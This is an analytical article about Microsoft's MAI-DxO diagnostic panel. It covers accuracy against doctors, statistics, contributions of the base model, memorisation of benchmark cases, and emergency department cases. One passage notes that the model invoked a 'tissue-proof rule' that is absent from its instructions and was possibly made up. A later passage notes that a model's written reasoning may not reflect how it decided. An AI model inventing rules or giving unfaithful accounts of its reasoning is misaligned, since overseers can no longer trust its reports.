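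The panel's notes begin in round 4, when IgG4-related disease was at the top of its list and it considered the IgG4 level the decisive test. Dr. Challenger pointed out that disease in the bones would make Erdheim-Chester disease, the correct diagnosis, more likely, but agreed that the blood test should come first because it was quicker and cheaper.

Dr. Test-Chooser added blood counts, basic chemistry and two markers of inflammation. Its stated reasons were to check for blood, kidney and liver problems and to measure the inflammation, so separating the three diseases was not the main purpose of these tests. The limit of three tests is loose, since the panel combined blood counts with chemistry in one order and the two inflammation markers in another, and Dr. Stewardship approved the whole set as three low-cost tests.

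After the normal IgG4 result, the panel moved IgG4-related disease to the bottom of its list and kept Erdheim-Chester disease ahead of lymphoma. This partly matches what Bayes' rule would predict. A normal level is about as likely in Erdheim-Chester disease as in lymphoma, so the result should not change their order. How far IgG4-related disease should fall depends on how many patients with that disease have normal levels. In the worked example, which used an invented figure of 30%, the disease kept a one-in-three chance. The panel gave no probabilities, so a reader cannot tell whether it lowered the disease by the right amount or by too much.

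In round 5, at least, the panel still considered IgG4-related disease, its earlier leading diagnosis. It asked the laboratory to stain the biopsy for IgG4 as well as for markers of histiocytes, so a single needle sample could test for both diseases. Dr. Challenger noted that signs of lymphoma in the sample would change the leading diagnosis again, and that the leg X-rays would still be useful because lymphoma seldom causes the same pattern in the bones. Dr. Stewardship approved the biopsy as essential under a "tissue-proof rule". The preprint's description of the roles does not mention this rule, so the model was either following an instruction that the researchers left out of their summary or had made it up. If the rule also applied to IgG4-related disease, the woman would have needed a biopsy whatever her IgG4 level was, though the blood test could still have changed the order of the list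 of diagnoses.

The decisive biopsy result was invented, and it matched the panel's prediction, including that the cells would carry the marker CD68 but not CD1a. Even without it, the real mutation and scans would have pointed strongly to a histiocyte disease. However, the normal IgG4 level, which first moved Erdheim-Chester disease to the top of the list, was also invented. A raised level would have fitted the panel's first guess, and the transcript cannot show whether the panel would then have reached the right diagnosis.

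After round 5, MAI-DxO gave a diagnosis of Erdheim-Chester disease. The software then sent the model a prompt asking whether it was sure. The prompt included instructions to consider other diseases and any further tests that could confirm or rule out the diagnosis, to prefer questions and cheaper or less invasive tests, and not to repeat a test. The model requested no more information and gave the same diagnosis, which matched the one in NEJM.

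The debate was milder than its name suggests. In both sets of notes, each role contributed a sentence or two, Dr. Challenger raised a doubt without opposing the order, and Dr. Stewardship approved everything. The leading diagnosis changed because of a test result, and no role had to persuade the others to drop the earlier one. The objections may still have helped, since Dr. Challenger mentioned the bones in round 4 and the panel ordered X-rays of them in round 5.

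### The scurvy case

In the *Science* paper's scurvy case, GPT-5 on its own attributed the patient's falls and weak legs to a nerve problem. Scurvy can cause bleeding that damages the femoral nerve in the thigh, according to Merck Manuals' *Vitamin C Deficiency*, so a nerve problem could have been part of the right answer. But it could not explain the bleeding gums and lost teeth. 字母榜 uses the case to illustrate Dr. Challenger's job, which is to keep the panel looking when a diagnosis explains the legs but not the gums. 字母榜 does not report whether Dr. Challenger or another role linked these symptoms to the patient's gastric bypass and diet.

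Bayes' rule helps explain why a single rare disease can be a better diagnosis than several common ones. Suppose a nerve disorder, a bleeding disorder and severe gum disease each independently affect 1 in 50 patients of this kind. Only 1 patient in 125,000 would have all three. Scurvy could affect just 1 in 10,000 and still be about twelve times as likely as that combination, if it explained the symptoms equally well. The patient's operation and diet make scurvy even more likely, but a doctor or a model has to ask about them first.

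## How did the doctors do, and was the comparison fair?

Generalist physicians diagnosed about one in five NEJM cases when working from memory and just over one in three with reference materials. MAI-DxO's lead over them is too large to be due to chance, but its size depends on which doctors took part and the conditions they worked under.

### The 21 doctors in the preprint

For the preprint, Nori and colleagues recruited 21 doctors practising in the US or the UK. Seventeen worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists. Their median experience was 12 years, and the middle half of the group had between 6 and 24 years. All worked alone, without references, on the 56 held-out cases.

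The researchers put the cases in a random order for each doctor, so tiredness or practice would not affect the same cases every time. The doctors could not adjust to the marking because they were not told whether their diagnoses were right.

The doctors completed an average of 36 of the 56 cases each and gave 764 diagnoses in total. On average, they spent 11.8 minutes on a case, asked 6.6 questions and ordered 7.2 tests. They got 19.9% of the diagnoses right, or about 152.

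The best of the 21 doctors scored 41%, but the top score in a group that size is partly luck. If every doctor had a true accuracy of 20% and completed 36 cases, the luckiest would typically score about 33%. So the best doctor was probably better than the average participant, unless that doctor completed only a few cases. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, scored higher than the best doctor, getting 49.3% on the full set of cases with only the baseline prompt.

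These scores are a poor measure of how well the doctors handle their usual patients, because NEJM chooses its cases for their difficulty. Physicians in the *Science* study did much better on the more typical emergency department cases.

### What reference materials added

In the *Science* study, physicians scored 22.3% without references and 36.1% in an open-book condition. According to 박, the open-book doctors could use textbooks and search the internet. 字母榜 reports that the participants came mainly from general practice and general internal medicine and that each worked alone. Neither account gives the number of doctors in each condition.

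The closed-book score is 2.4 percentage points higher than the preprint's 19.9%. Different doctors or different grading could easily produce a change that small. If Microsoft had regraded the original 764 diagnoses, only 18 more would have had to pass to raise the score by that much. The preprint's Judge did tend to grade strictly. Either way, the change hardly affects the comparison with MAI-DxO.

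Doctors scored 13.8 points higher when they could use references, which closes a little under a quarter of the gap between the closed-book doctors and MAI-DxO. If different doctors took part in the two conditions, some of that gain could reflect a difference in skill.

References may not have helped more because a doctor has to know what to look up. A textbook chapter on Erdheim-Chester disease is very useful to a doctor who already suspects it, but a search for "breathlessness and swelling" returns heart failure, kidney disease and many other common causes. The open-book doctors also still had to ask the Gatekeeper for the right findings, which a search engine could not do for them.

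Internet access creates another problem, because the NEJM cases and their solutions are online. Neither 字母榜 nor 박 explains how Microsoft kept the open-book doctors from finding them. It is possible to work out how much this could have mattered. Suppose references gave no honest help at all, and the whole gain came from doctors who found the published solution. If they found it in a share *x* of cases and otherwise did as well as the closed-book doctors, then:

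x + (1 − x) × 0.223 = 0.361

This gives *x* = 0.18, so doctors would have found the solution in fewer than one case in five. Finding it would have raised the doctors' score, so removing that gain would widen MAI-DxO's lead. At the extreme, the open-book score would fall back to 22.3%.

Nori and colleagues gave a second reason for banning searches in the preprint. Some search engines show AI-written summaries, which might contain diagnostic hints, and the researchers wanted to measure what the doctors could do on their own. Such summaries would also have helped the open-book doctors if they saw them, so part of their 36.1% may have come from a language model.

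The closed-book condition is more even in one respect. The preprint describes no search tool for MAI-DxO, so the system, like the doctors, relied on what it had already learned. But its base model had learned from far more text than any doctor could read, and patients don't benefit when doctors refuse to look things up. The open-book score is therefore the better guide to what a generalist could do in practice.

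### Why did MAI-DxO ask so many more questions?

In the *Science* study, doctors asked about 5.6 questions before ordering their first test, compared with 25.5 for MAI-DxO. The system therefore had much more information about the patient's history when it chose its first test.

One case in the preprint shows how useful a single question can be. A patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal became intoxicated after swallowing hand sanitizer. OpenAI's o3, without the orchestrator, suspected antibiotics were the cause and ordered a brain scan and a recording of the brain's electrical activity. MAI-DxO considered poisons the patient could have found in the hospital and asked about hand sanitizer before ordering anything. The patient admitted drinking it, and a blood test confirmed the diagnosis.

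The doctors may have asked fewer questions because they believed they had heard enough, or because typing was slow. In the preprint, they made about 14 requests in 11.8 minutes, or one every 51 seconds, including time spent reading the replies and thinking. At that pace, a doctor would need more than 20 minutes to ask 25 questions before ordering the first test. MAI-DxO could send five questions in one message and did not have to type them.

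Microsoft found no difference in the AI's accuracy between single and batched requests, but it didn't run this check on the doctors, so the result doesn't show whether the chat window put them at a disadvantage. A language model can send 25 separate messages without tiring, while a doctor with 30 more cases to do might well stop after six. To find out whether this mattered, Microsoft would have to give some doctors a form that accepts several questions at once, or let them dictate.

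More questions might have helped a doctor who knew the disease but did not think of it, as with the patient who drank hand sanitizer, but would not have helped one who had never heard of the disease. The published averages do not show how many errors were of each kind.

### Would specialists or a team have done better?

The comparison left out the specialists or teams of doctors who usually handle such cases, as Сизов and Fox News' *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026) both note. After the preprint appeared, The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* pointed out that the 21 doctors had no access to specialists or colleagues.

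Nori and colleagues accept this, and state in *Science* that their results do not establish that MAI-DxO is superior to specialists. In the preprint, they say they recruited only generalists because the cases cover so many fields, and acknowledge that these doctors might refer the harder cases to someone else. They also leave open whether researchers should compare an AI system with one physician or with a hospital's whole team.

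They justify using generalists by arguing that one base model has both a generalist's range and much of a specialist's depth, which no individual doctor has. This is a reasonable explanation of why MAI-DxO won, but a less convincing reason for comparing it with generalists, because hospitals solved the same problem long ago by having doctors with different knowledge work together.

A rough calculation shows how much teamwork might matter. Suppose generalists with reference materials work on a case separately, each is right 36.1% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. Three doctors would all be wrong in 0.639³, or 26%, of cases, so at least one would be right in the other 74%. With five doctors, at least one would be right in 89% of cases, which is higher than MAI-DxO's score.

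A real group of generalists would probably do worse than this calculation suggests, because all of them may miss a very rare disease, and the group would also have to recognise which member was right. But doctors who talk to one another can reach a diagnosis that none of them would have reached alone, and a team that included the right specialist could do much better still. A team's possible scores therefore range widely, and some are close to MAI-DxO's.

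The cases themselves provide a little evidence about teams. Doctors eventually diagnosed each one, usually in a large hospital with many specialists, so doctors could identify these diseases when they had enough time, tests and colleagues. This doesn't show that teams solve every case, because the journal would have had no diagnosis to publish for a case that stayed unsolved.

Jakob Kather of Heidelberg University Hospital and colleagues tested another AI system, MIRA, on more than 500 emergency department cases. MIRA questioned a simulated patient, ordered tests and planned treatment. Its diagnostic accuracy averaged 87.8%, against 78.1% for a group of six doctors from different specialties, according to 冯维维 (2026), in *堪比内科医生，科学家开发医疗AI模型管理患者*. That lead of about 10 points is much smaller than MAI-DxO's 47-point lead over open-book generalists. But MIRA is a different system and its cases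 were probably easier, so the result doesn't show how far specialists would narrow the gap on NEJM cases.

Testing specialists on SDBench would be complicated. If Microsoft sent each case to a doctor in the relevant field, the choice of doctor would be a clue, because an oncologist would assume the case involved cancer. If it sent cases to specialists at random, most would be working outside their field. A better design might let a generalist start each case and refer it to a specialist at any point. The specialist would see everything found so far, and Microsoft could score the referral along with the diagnosis.

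The comparison with generalists is more relevant where no specialist is available. Nori and colleagues mention clinicians in remote and poorly resourced places, and Dominic King of Microsoft AI told TechCrunch, as Сизов reports, that the biggest problem in health care is the growing gap between the demand for medical expertise and its supply. But the Gatekeeper supplies results for any test a participant orders, while a remote clinic may lack the biopsies and genetic tests that these cases often require, which would limit the use of an AI system that recommends them.

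Microsoft's claim in *Science* is therefore narrower than "better than doctors". Revell (2026) keeps to this narrower claim in *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses*, and the study supports it.

### Did the AI have an easier set of cases?

The preprint compared doctors' scores on the 56 held-out cases, which were the newest, with the AI systems' scores on all 304. This could have been unfair to the doctors if the newest cases were harder than the rest.

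The newest 56 cases seem to have been slightly easier, at least for the AI systems. Nori and colleagues found that these systems tended to do better on them than on the full set of 304. MAI-DxO's standard configuration, running on o3, solved 81.9% of the full set, and MAI-DxO on o3 solved 83.9% of the 56 in the check on batches. The system led the doctors by 64 points when both were scored on the 56 cases, but by 62 when its score came from all 304, so the mismatch slightly understated its lead.

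Nori and colleagues pool the validation and test cases in their published results, so MAI-DxO's score on the cases the doctors saw is a better basis for comparing it with the doctors in the *Science* study than the headline figure of 83.2%. The preprint suggests that the two scores will differ by a few points.

### How precise are the scores?

The usual 95% margin of error for a share *p* of *n* independent cases is:

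margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

MAI-DxO scored 83.2% on 304 cases, with a 95% margin of error of 1.96 × √(0.832 × 0.168 / 304), or 4.2 percentage points. It scored 83.9% on 56 cases, with a margin of 9.6 points.

With 764 diagnoses, the formula gives a much more precise result for the doctors, but it overstates that precision because it assumes that every diagnosis is independent. An average of nearly 14 doctors attempted each case, and if a case involved a disease that hardly any generalist knows, most of them would get it wrong together. Their diagnoses are therefore less informative about doctors' general accuracy than the same number would be if each were for a different patient.

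Statisticians adjust for this by calculating an effective number of diagnoses:

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here *m* is the average number of diagnoses per case, and ρ (rho) measures how similar doctors' results on the same case are, where 0 means they are unrelated and 1 means they are always all correct or all incorrect. The preprint doesn't report ρ. If it were 0.3, a value chosen only for illustration, the 764 diagnoses would be equivalent to about 159 independent ones.

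| Score | Assumption | Effective number | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAI-DxO, 83.2% | One result per case | 304 | 4.2 points |
| MAI-DxO on o3, 83.9% | One result per case | 56 | 9.6 points |
| Preprint doctors, 19.9% | All diagnoses independent | 764 | 2.8 points |
| Preprint doctors, 19.9% | ρ = 0.3 | 159 | 6.2 points |
| Preprint doctors, 19.9% | Doctors always right or wrong together | 56 | 10.5 points |

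The true margin of error for the doctors is between 2.8 and 10.5 points, and probably not near either end. Both figures are slightly too low, because diagnoses by the same doctor also resemble one another. A strong doctor who completed 50 cases would raise the average more than one who completed 15.

Microsoft could have measured the doctors' accuracy more precisely by spreading the same 764 diagnoses over all 304 cases. Each case would then have had two or three doctors instead of nearly 14, and with ρ still at 0.3, the margin of error would have fallen from 6.2 points to 3.4. Using only 56 cases made it easier to compare the doctors with one another, and because those cases were recent, the doctors were less likely to have read them in the journal.

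None of this changes the main finding. Even with the widest margin of error for the doctors, MAI-DxO's lead on the 56 cases is 64 points, plus or minus about 14. If the open-book doctors in the *Science* study had also seen just 56 cases and had always been right or wrong together, their score of 36.1% would have a margin of error of 12.6 points, and MAI-DxO would still lead by at least about 34 points.

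The 2.4-point change in the closed-book score between the two versions is well within what chance could produce. The two scores in the check on batches were equal at 83.9%, but each represents 47 correct answers out of 56. With so few cases, a real difference of a few points could easily have gone unnoticed.

### Did the doctors try hard enough?

In practice, a doctor with a puzzling case may think about it for days, read about it at home and see the patient again. The 21 doctors in the preprint spent less than 12 minutes on each case. No patient could die from their mistakes, and Nori and colleagues encouraged speed by asking them to complete as many cases as they could during the study period. The average doctor spent about seven hours on the study, and another ten minutes per case would have added six hours.

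The doctors had no time limit, and the preprint does not mention payment or any reward for a correct diagnosis. It describes the physicians' results as a first-order approximation. That description is fair, because their scores depended on how much effort they made and nobody measured it.

Doctors whose tests cost more tended to be more accurate, although the correlation was weaker than for the language models. They may have been more thorough, but they may also have known more and so thought of specialised tests that the others didn't consider.

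Microsoft may already have the data to examine this. Because each doctor saw the cases in a random order, the first ten and the last ten should be about equally difficult on average. Lower accuracy on the last ten would suggest that the doctors grew tired or lost interest. A new trial could go further by paying some doctors for each correct diagnosis and others for their time. Extra effort would have to more than double the doctors' open-book score to match MAI-DxO's.

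## Does the accuracy come from the panel, the base model or memory?

GPT-5 solved 78.9% of the NEJM cases with only the baseline prompt and 83.2% inside MAI-DxO, so most of the system's lead over the doctors comes from OpenAI's model and only a little from Microsoft's panel. Other base models gain much more from the panel, and one newer model does surprisingly badly without it. Some of the models' training data may also have included the cases and their solutions.

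### Scores with and without the panel

Microsoft ran models from several companies on the NEJM cases, first with the baseline prompt and then inside MAI-DxO with no budget limit. The figures below for GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a fast, inexpensive Google model, come from Сизов, who gives some of them only approximately. The o3 figures are from the 2025 preprint.

| Base model | Baseline prompt | Inside MAI-DxO | Gain in points | Share of errors removed |
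|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.4% | Nearly 69% | About 22 | About 42% |
| GPT-5.5 | 72% | Nearly 87% | About 15 | About 53% |
| GPT-5 | 78.9% | 83.2% | 4.3 | 20% |
| o3 (preprint) | 78.6% | 81.9% | 3.3 | 15% |

The last column shows the gain divided by the share of cases the model got wrong on its own. GPT-5 failed on 21.1% of cases with the baseline prompt, so a gain of 4.3 points removed about a fifth of its errors.

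The open-book doctors scored 36.1%. MAI-DxO on GPT-5 beat them by 47.1 points and GPT-5 alone beat them by 42.8, so the base model accounts for 91% of the lead. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the panel contributes more than the model. The model alone beat the doctors by about 10 points, and the panel added another 22.

A strong base model still matters more for accuracy than a good panel. GPT-5 with the baseline prompt scores about 10 points higher than Gemini 2.5 Flash with the full MAI-DxO system. Yesil (2026), in *Microsoft Diagnostic AI Beats Generalists On Hard Cases*, concluded that the underlying models "still do the heavy lifting", and Begeek's *DxO* (2026) also reported that the results depend strongly on the base model. Both relied on Microsoft's figures, so neither is independent evidence.

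The preprint reported that the panel raised accuracy by an average of 11 percentage points across models from different providers. That average includes weak models that a hospital would be unlikely to choose, so it is a poor estimate of how much the panel adds to a model like GPT-5.

### Could GPT-5's gain be luck?

The 4.3-point difference is 13 more correct cases out of 304 (253 instead of 240). Chance variation between runs could produce a difference this large, so it needs a statistical test.

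In the preprint, Nori and colleagues used a paired permutation test. Each case had two results, one with the baseline prompt and one with MAI-DxO. For each case, they randomly swapped the two results or left them alone, then recalculated the overall gain, repeating the whole process 10,000 times. If the panel makes no difference, the labels on the two results are arbitrary, and the random swaps will often produce a gain as large as the real one.

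For most of the models, fewer than 0.5% of the shuffles did. The exceptions were o3 and o4-mini, whose accuracy gains were not statistically significant. The gain on o3 was 10 cases, slightly smaller than the gain on GPT-5.

Whether a gain of 13 cases would pass the test depends on how many cases changed in each direction. Cases that GPT-5 solved both with and without the panel, or missed both ways, don't affect the result. If the panel solved 20 cases that GPT-5 alone had missed and missed 7 that it had solved, chance would produce a gain that large about 1% of the time. If those numbers were 40 and 27, chance would produce the same net gain about 7% of the time. The panel therefore probably improved GPT-5's accuracy, but this isn't certain.

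The gain on GPT-5.5, by contrast, is almost certainly not due to chance. The model missed about 85 cases on its own, and adding the panel produced a net gain of about 45. The panel can have corrected at most those 85, so it got at most about 40 cases wrong that the model alone had right. Even a split of 85 to 40 would almost never occur by chance.

### Why do weaker models gain more?

Microsoft's researchers said gains naturally shrink as models approach a theoretical maximum, according to Сизов. This is partly because the panel has fewer errors to correct in a stronger model. GPT-5 missed 64 cases on its own, while Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 163.

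A ceiling on scores cannot fully explain why the panel helped some models more than others. The panel removed 42% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's errors and 20% of GPT-5's, and these shares would be roughly equal if a ceiling were the only cause. MAI-DxO also reached nearly 87% with GPT-5.5, so 83.2% was not the highest possible score.

Nori and colleagues suggest that the panel gives weaker models a structure they can't supply themselves. In the baseline runs, these models considered fewer diseases and so never ordered the tests that would have confirmed or excluded the right one, which the researchers call a false economy. Two of the panel's roles, Dr. Hypothesis and Dr. Test-Chooser, address this problem. Reasoning models such as o3 and GPT-5 already do much of the same work before they answer.

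The pattern also shows that weaker models can fail even when they have the medical knowledge to solve a case. MAI-DxO adds no medical knowledge, so a model that solves a case only with the panel's help must already have contained information about the disease. Gemini 2.5 Flash solved about 68 more cases inside MAI-DxO than without it. In at least that many cases, it had failed on its own because it did not list the disease as a possibility, did not request the finding that would reveal it, or settled on another diagnosis too soon.

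MAI-DxO on Gemini 2.5 Flash still missed about 95 cases, while GPT-5 with no panel missed only 64. Some of those 95 errors probably come from gaps in the smaller model's knowledge of certain diseases, which more discussion among five copies of that model would not fill. The panel may also help only models above some minimum capability, since the preprint claims a consistent benefit only for "sufficiently capable" models. A model has to follow fairly long instructions and keep track of a case over many rounds before the panel can help it.

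### Why did GPT-5.5 do worse than GPT-5 on its own?

GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, is newer than GPT-5 but scored about 7 points lower with the baseline prompt, a difference of about 21 cases. A gap that size would be at the edge of what chance could produce if the two models had taken separate sets of 304 cases. They took the same set, so chance is a less likely explanation.

GPT-5.5 does not seem to know less medicine than GPT-5, because it did slightly better inside MAI-DxO, although that difference of about 11 cases could easily be chance. The likelier cause is how the model behaves when its instructions leave most decisions to it. The baseline prompt does this by letting the model decide how much investigation is enough.

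In the preprint, which appeared before either model, Nori and colleagues offer a possible explanation. After a model has learned from a large body of text, its developers train it further to behave as a general assistant, which is called post-training. Nori and colleagues suggest that a model given only a simple prompt falls back on habits from post-training, and that MAI-DxO may override them. An assistant that has learned to answer promptly and ask few questions would suit most purposes, but might commit to a diagnosis after too little investigation.

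Two other results are consistent with this. The panel cut GPT-5's test costs substantially but GPT-5.5's only slightly, as one would expect if GPT-5.5 was already ordering fewer tests. On the emergency department cases, GPT-5.5 scored about 85% with or without the panel, perhaps because stopping early does less harm when the disease is common.

None of this proves that GPT-5.5 stopped too soon. Microsoft could check by counting the questions GPT-5.5 asked and the tests it ordered in the cases that only the panel solved. If GPT-5.5 investigated those cases as thoroughly as GPT-5 did and still got them wrong, its errors would need another explanation, such as how it interpreted the results.

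A score under the baseline prompt reflects both the base model's ability and how well that model happens to suit a short, plain instruction. For GPT-5.5, some of the 15 points credited to the panel may come from fixing a poor match between the model and the prompt.

### Could one better prompt replace the panel?

The baseline prompt is only about a hundred words long, most of them about formatting. It contains no instructions to list possible diseases, look for evidence against the leading diagnosis, or consider the cost of tests. Microsoft used the same short prompt for every model to make the comparison fair.

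The comparison between the baseline prompt and the panel is less even. Developers refined MAI-DxO on the 248 older cases, while the baseline prompt was deliberately minimal. A gain over that baseline shows that MAI-DxO's instructions work better than very little instruction, but not that the model needs to simulate five doctors.

MAI-DxO also changes several things at once: what the model writes before it acts, how many tests it can order in a round, and whether it has to confirm its diagnosis. Since one model writes every role, a single set of instructions could ask for the same reasoning without mentioning any doctors. An experiment that separated these parts would compare four versions on the same cases:

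- the baseline prompt;
- the baseline prompt, with the software asking "are you sure?" before it accepts a diagnosis;
- a longer prompt that asks for the ranked list, the counter-arguments and the cost comparison in one voice, with the same limits and the same final check;
- MAI-DxO.

If the longer prompt matched MAI-DxO, the benefit would come from the procedure rather than the role-play. If MAI-DxO did better, having the model argue with itself under different names would have some value. It plausibly does, because a model writing in one voice may skip over the evidence against its own idea, and making it write as a critic forces it to produce an objection.

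GPT-5 would need to solve only 13 more cases to match the panel, which seems achievable with a better prompt. GPT-5.5 would need to solve about 45 more, but if its main fault is stopping early, a couple of sentences telling it not to might recover many of them.

The preprint's ensemble raises a similar problem, because it combines the effect of the panel with the effect of extra attempts. On o3, the panel solved 10 more cases than the baseline prompt, and running several panels and choosing among their answers solved another 11. Repeating the work helped at least as much as organising it into roles. The ensemble's gain over a single baseline run was statistically significant, but a fair comparison for its 85.5% would be several runs of o3 with the baseline prompt, followed by one call that picks the best diagnosis.

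### Other comparisons of agents and single models

Researchers outside Microsoft have also asked whether medical AI improves when several agents share a task. An agent here is a language model that has a set job and can take actions, such as ordering a test or searching a database. The evidence suggests that the base model usually matters more than sharing the task among agents.

General-purpose agent systems plan their own steps and can browse the web and run code. They have achieved only modest gains over plain language models on several medical benchmarks, including AgentClinic, a step-by-step diagnostic simulation similar to SDBench. The agents used more than ten times as much text as the plain models and took more than twice as long. MAI-DxO is simpler, with one model and no outside tools, so these results do not apply to it directly. They do suggest that a gain of about 4 points on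 a strong model is fairly typical.

Single models can also beat physicians without a panel. The April 2026 *Science* study from Harvard and Beth Israel tested OpenAI's o1, which is older than o3. The model consistently outperformed physicians on a range of diagnostic reasoning tasks, according to epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026). That fits the GPT-5 results, where the model alone accounts for most of the lead.

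Adding parts to a system can even make it worse. Nori and colleagues cite Bedi and colleagues on the need to optimise medical agents as a whole system. Bedi and colleagues describe an "optimization paradox", in which combining the best individual components does not produce the best diagnostician. For instance, one agent may gather information very well but pass it on in a form that the next agent misreads.

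MAI-DxO avoids some of this because the same model writes every role and reads the whole case, but its roles can still conflict. On o3, accuracy fell two points when the panel had to track its spending, because a test that looks like poor value would occasionally have revealed the disease.

Accuracy may also be too narrow a standard for judging a panel. Ruhrberg Estévez and Kather (2026), in *How to benchmark medical AI agents*, argue that tests of medical agents should cover their reasoning, the safety of the process and their use of resources, as well as the final answer. By this standard, MAI-DxO could be worth using on GPT-5 even if the extra 13 cases were luck, because GPT-5 orders cheaper investigations inside the panel. The panel also leaves a written list of candidate diagnoses and objections that a doctor can read. That record is useful only if it reflects how the model reached its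 decision, which a language model's written reasoning does not always do.

Antipov reported that no independent group had replicated Microsoft's results by 24 October 2026. The most important figure, GPT-5's 78.9%, is also the easiest to check, because licensed groups can run the baseline agent that Nori and colleagues released. Checking the panel's contribution would require rebuilding MAI-DxO, and a lower score could mean either that the panel helps less than Microsoft found or that the rebuilt system was a poor copy.

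### Had the models read the cases before?

A model trained on an NEJM case may match the patient to the article and reproduce the published diagnosis. This is called memorisation. Unlike textbook knowledge of what Erdheim-Chester disease looks like, which can help diagnose the next patient who has it, a memorised diagnosis is only useful for the case in the article.

The NEJM cases are behind a paywall, but the preprint acknowledges that some models may have trained on them. Its main defence is the 56 held-out cases, which one caption describes as "provably outside the training corpora". The main text makes the weaker and safer claim that most of them appeared after the models' training data ended.

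For o3, knowing only that most of the 56 cases could not have been in the training data is enough to rule out memory as the main explanation. "Most" means at least 29 cases, so at most 27 could have been in the data. In the check on batched requests, MAI-DxO on o3 solved 47 of the 56. If o3 had memorised all 27 and solved them all that way, it would still have solved 20 of the other 29, or 69%, a far higher share than the unaided doctors solved.

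The defence is weaker for newer models, because they have more recent training data but are tested on the same cases. NEJM published its eighteenth case of 2025 on 26 June, or about three a month. At that rate, the 56 held-out cases cover roughly the 18 months up to the middle of 2025.

| Training data ends | Held-out cases published afterwards (estimate) |
|---|---|
| June 2024 | 36 of 56 |
| September 2024 | 27 of 56 |
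| December 2024 | 18 of 56 |
| June 2025 or later | None |

OpenAI gives 30 September 2024 as the end of GPT-5's training data, so only about half of the held-out cases are certainly new to it. The headline score of 83.2% covers all 304 cases, about nine in ten of which were published before that date. GPT-5.5 came out roughly ten months after the newest case. If its training data runs to the summer of 2025 or beyond, it could include every case in the benchmark, and publication dates could no longer show that any case was new to the model. The preprint also describes some of the cases along with their diagnoses, which has made a few solutions easier to find.

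That a model could have read a case doesn't mean that it remembers it, so the scores themselves are a second source of evidence. Nori and colleagues found that MAI-DxO did about as well on the held-out cases as on the older ones, and concluded that memorisation was not driving the results. If a model recalls a share *r* of the older cases and solves a share *a* of the rest by reasoning, then:

score on older cases = r + (1 − r) × a

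If a model solved 80% of new cases (*a*) and recalled half of the older ones, it would score 90% on the older cases, only 10 points higher. The increase is small because the model would have solved most of the recalled cases anyway. But the comparison between 248 older cases and 56 newer ones has a margin of error of about 11 points, so it could miss this much recall. Equal scores show that o3's accuracy does not fall sharply on unfamiliar cases, which is the more important point, but they don't rule out that it remembers some of the older ones.

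With the baseline prompt, GPT-5.5 scored 7 points lower than GPT-5, which is some evidence against memory as a major source of accuracy. GPT-5.5 was the model most likely to have been trained on the cases, so it should have beaten GPT-5 if recall mattered that much.

Memory could still have helped GPT-5.5 inside the panel. The opening summary may be too short for a model to recognise the article, but MAI-DxO asks many more questions than a doctor does, and each answer adds details that might help the model recognise the published case. Some of GPT-5.5's 15-point gain could then come from recognition, although it would look like better reasoning. The lack of any gain on the emergency department cases would fit this explanation, since those come from hospital records with restricted access, but it would fit equally well if those cases are simply easier and the panel has less to add.

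Microsoft could test for memorization with the instant-answer version of MAI-DxO, which receives only a case's opening summary. That summary rarely contains enough evidence to identify a rare disease, so a model that did much better on old summaries than on new ones would probably have memorized the old cases. Researchers could also change the details of an old case so that a different disease becomes the right answer, and check whether the model still gives the published one.

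Testing on new cases would give the clearest answer. At three a month, NEJM will have published about 24 between GPT-5.5's release and the end of 2026, and none of them can have been in the model's original training data. A score on 24 cases has a margin of error of about 13 points, which is too wide to measure a small effect of memory but narrow enough to show whether GPT-5.5 inside MAI-DxO still scores in the 80s or falls towards the doctors' scores.

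## How did it do on emergency department cases?

NEJM chooses patients whose illnesses puzzled their doctors, so a high score on its cases is weak evidence of accuracy on more usual ones. Microsoft therefore also tested MAI-DxO on 325 patients admitted through the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, a teaching hospital in Boston. The system got 261 of these cases right (80.3%), while physicians got 46.8% right. Microsoft describes the cases as common emergency visits, according to *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家.

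### The hospital's records

The cases come from MIMIC-IV-ED, a research database covering about 425,000 emergency department stays between 2011 and 2019. To remove the patients' identities, Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues (*MIMIC-IV-ED*, 2023) replaced names and other identifying text with three underscores. They also moved each patient's dates to a random point between 2100 and 2200, keeping events in order.

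The database records what staff noted at triage, the quick assessment on arrival used to decide who is seen first. The triage record includes the patient's main complaint, temperature, heart rate, breathing rate, blood pressure, oxygen level, pain level and an urgency score from 1 to 5. An SDBench encounter opens with a short summary, and the triage record is the natural source of that summary for an emergency patient.

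MIMIC-IV-ED has no written histories, laboratory results or scan reports, so it does not contain enough information for the Gatekeeper to answer a participant's questions. Researchers get these records by linking each stay to related databases. One of them, *MIMIC-IV-Note*, holds 331,794 discharge summaries, the letters doctors write when a patient leaves hospital. According to MIMIC's documentation, the notes cover hospitalised patients, which would explain why Microsoft used only admissions.

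### What counts as the right answer?

Participants had to find the diagnosis in the patient's record, but an admitted patient can have more than one diagnosis. Johnson and colleagues say that trained coders assign up to nine diagnosis codes for billing to each emergency visit after the patient has left the department. The hospital stay that follows has its own codes.

The two sets can differ. For example, the emergency codes for a patient with pain in the lower right abdomen might include only "abdominal pain", while the hospital codes, assigned after a scan and an operation, include "acute appendicitis". A participant who answered "appendicitis" would match the hospital's diagnosis but be more specific than the emergency department's. The hospital diagnosis is usually the better standard, although it may depend on tests that nobody had done on the first day.

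### How a hospital note differs from a teaching case

Whoever writes up an NEJM case knows the diagnosis and includes the evidence for it. Hospital staff write notes to look after the patient, and may leave out anything that seemed unimportant or that everyone on the ward already knew. Johnson and colleagues warn that the records have missing entries and implausible measurements, and do not clearly document even major events, such as inserting a breathing tube.

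Hospital records contain many routine results. *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* (Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 36 blood measurements, one or two scans and one microbiology test per patient in 574 admissions from the same hospital. A participant who orders a routine blood test will therefore often get a real result, but the Gatekeeper would have to invent a result for a test that the patient's doctors saw no reason to order.

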